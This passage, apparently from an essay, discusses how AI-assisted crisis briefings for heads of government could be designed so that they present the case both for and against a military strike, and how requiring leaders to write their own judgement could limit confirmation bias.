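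The president now has an alternative that the armed forces could carry out, and three reasons to question the consensus: the exercise report, the shared summary and the two undecided advisers. The president also has a little more political cover, having no longer rejected the only serious plan on record. The page takes perhaps a minute longer to read, but the president can see from it how to use the remaining time, starting with questions to those two advisers.

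Even with the new layout, finding the exercise report required someone to ask a system or a person to search the raw intelligence for signs that no attack was coming. A section headed "For waiting" makes that search more likely, because leaving it empty would look careless, but a hurried drafter could fill it with generalities.

The second briefing could also lead to disaster. If the exercise is a cover and the missiles hit a city at four o'clock, an inquiry will ask why one uncertain report was given so much weight when five advisers wanted to act. In that case, the first briefing would have produced the better outcome. Over many crises, the second should do better if the evidence it adds helps leaders tell sound advice from unsound, and worse if it mainly makes them hesitate.

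### Leaders who choose the case that suits them

A briefing that argues well both for and against a strike could make it easier for leaders to accept only the advice they already agree with, because it gives them a good case for either choice. In the nuclear workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe, participants trusted AI output when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it didn't. A president who has already decided to bomb the launchers can read only the section headed "For striking now" and quote it on television.

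Recording the president's view before the briefing would at least show whether the briefing changed it. The system could also prompt the president for a one-sentence answer to the strongest opposing argument before it accepted an order. Before ordering a strike, for example, the president might have to explain why the exercise report is probably a deception. A president who can't answer may notice the gap in their reasoning, and an answer would give the advisers something specific to challenge.

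A head of government can refuse to answer, and staff may fill in the box for an impatient president. The organisation could make that harder by deciding, before any crisis, which decisions require the leader's own written judgement and setting aside time for it. KIberblick reports that Anthropic's researchers recommended something similar for teams of experts, because a signature is now weaker evidence that the signer exercised independent judgement.
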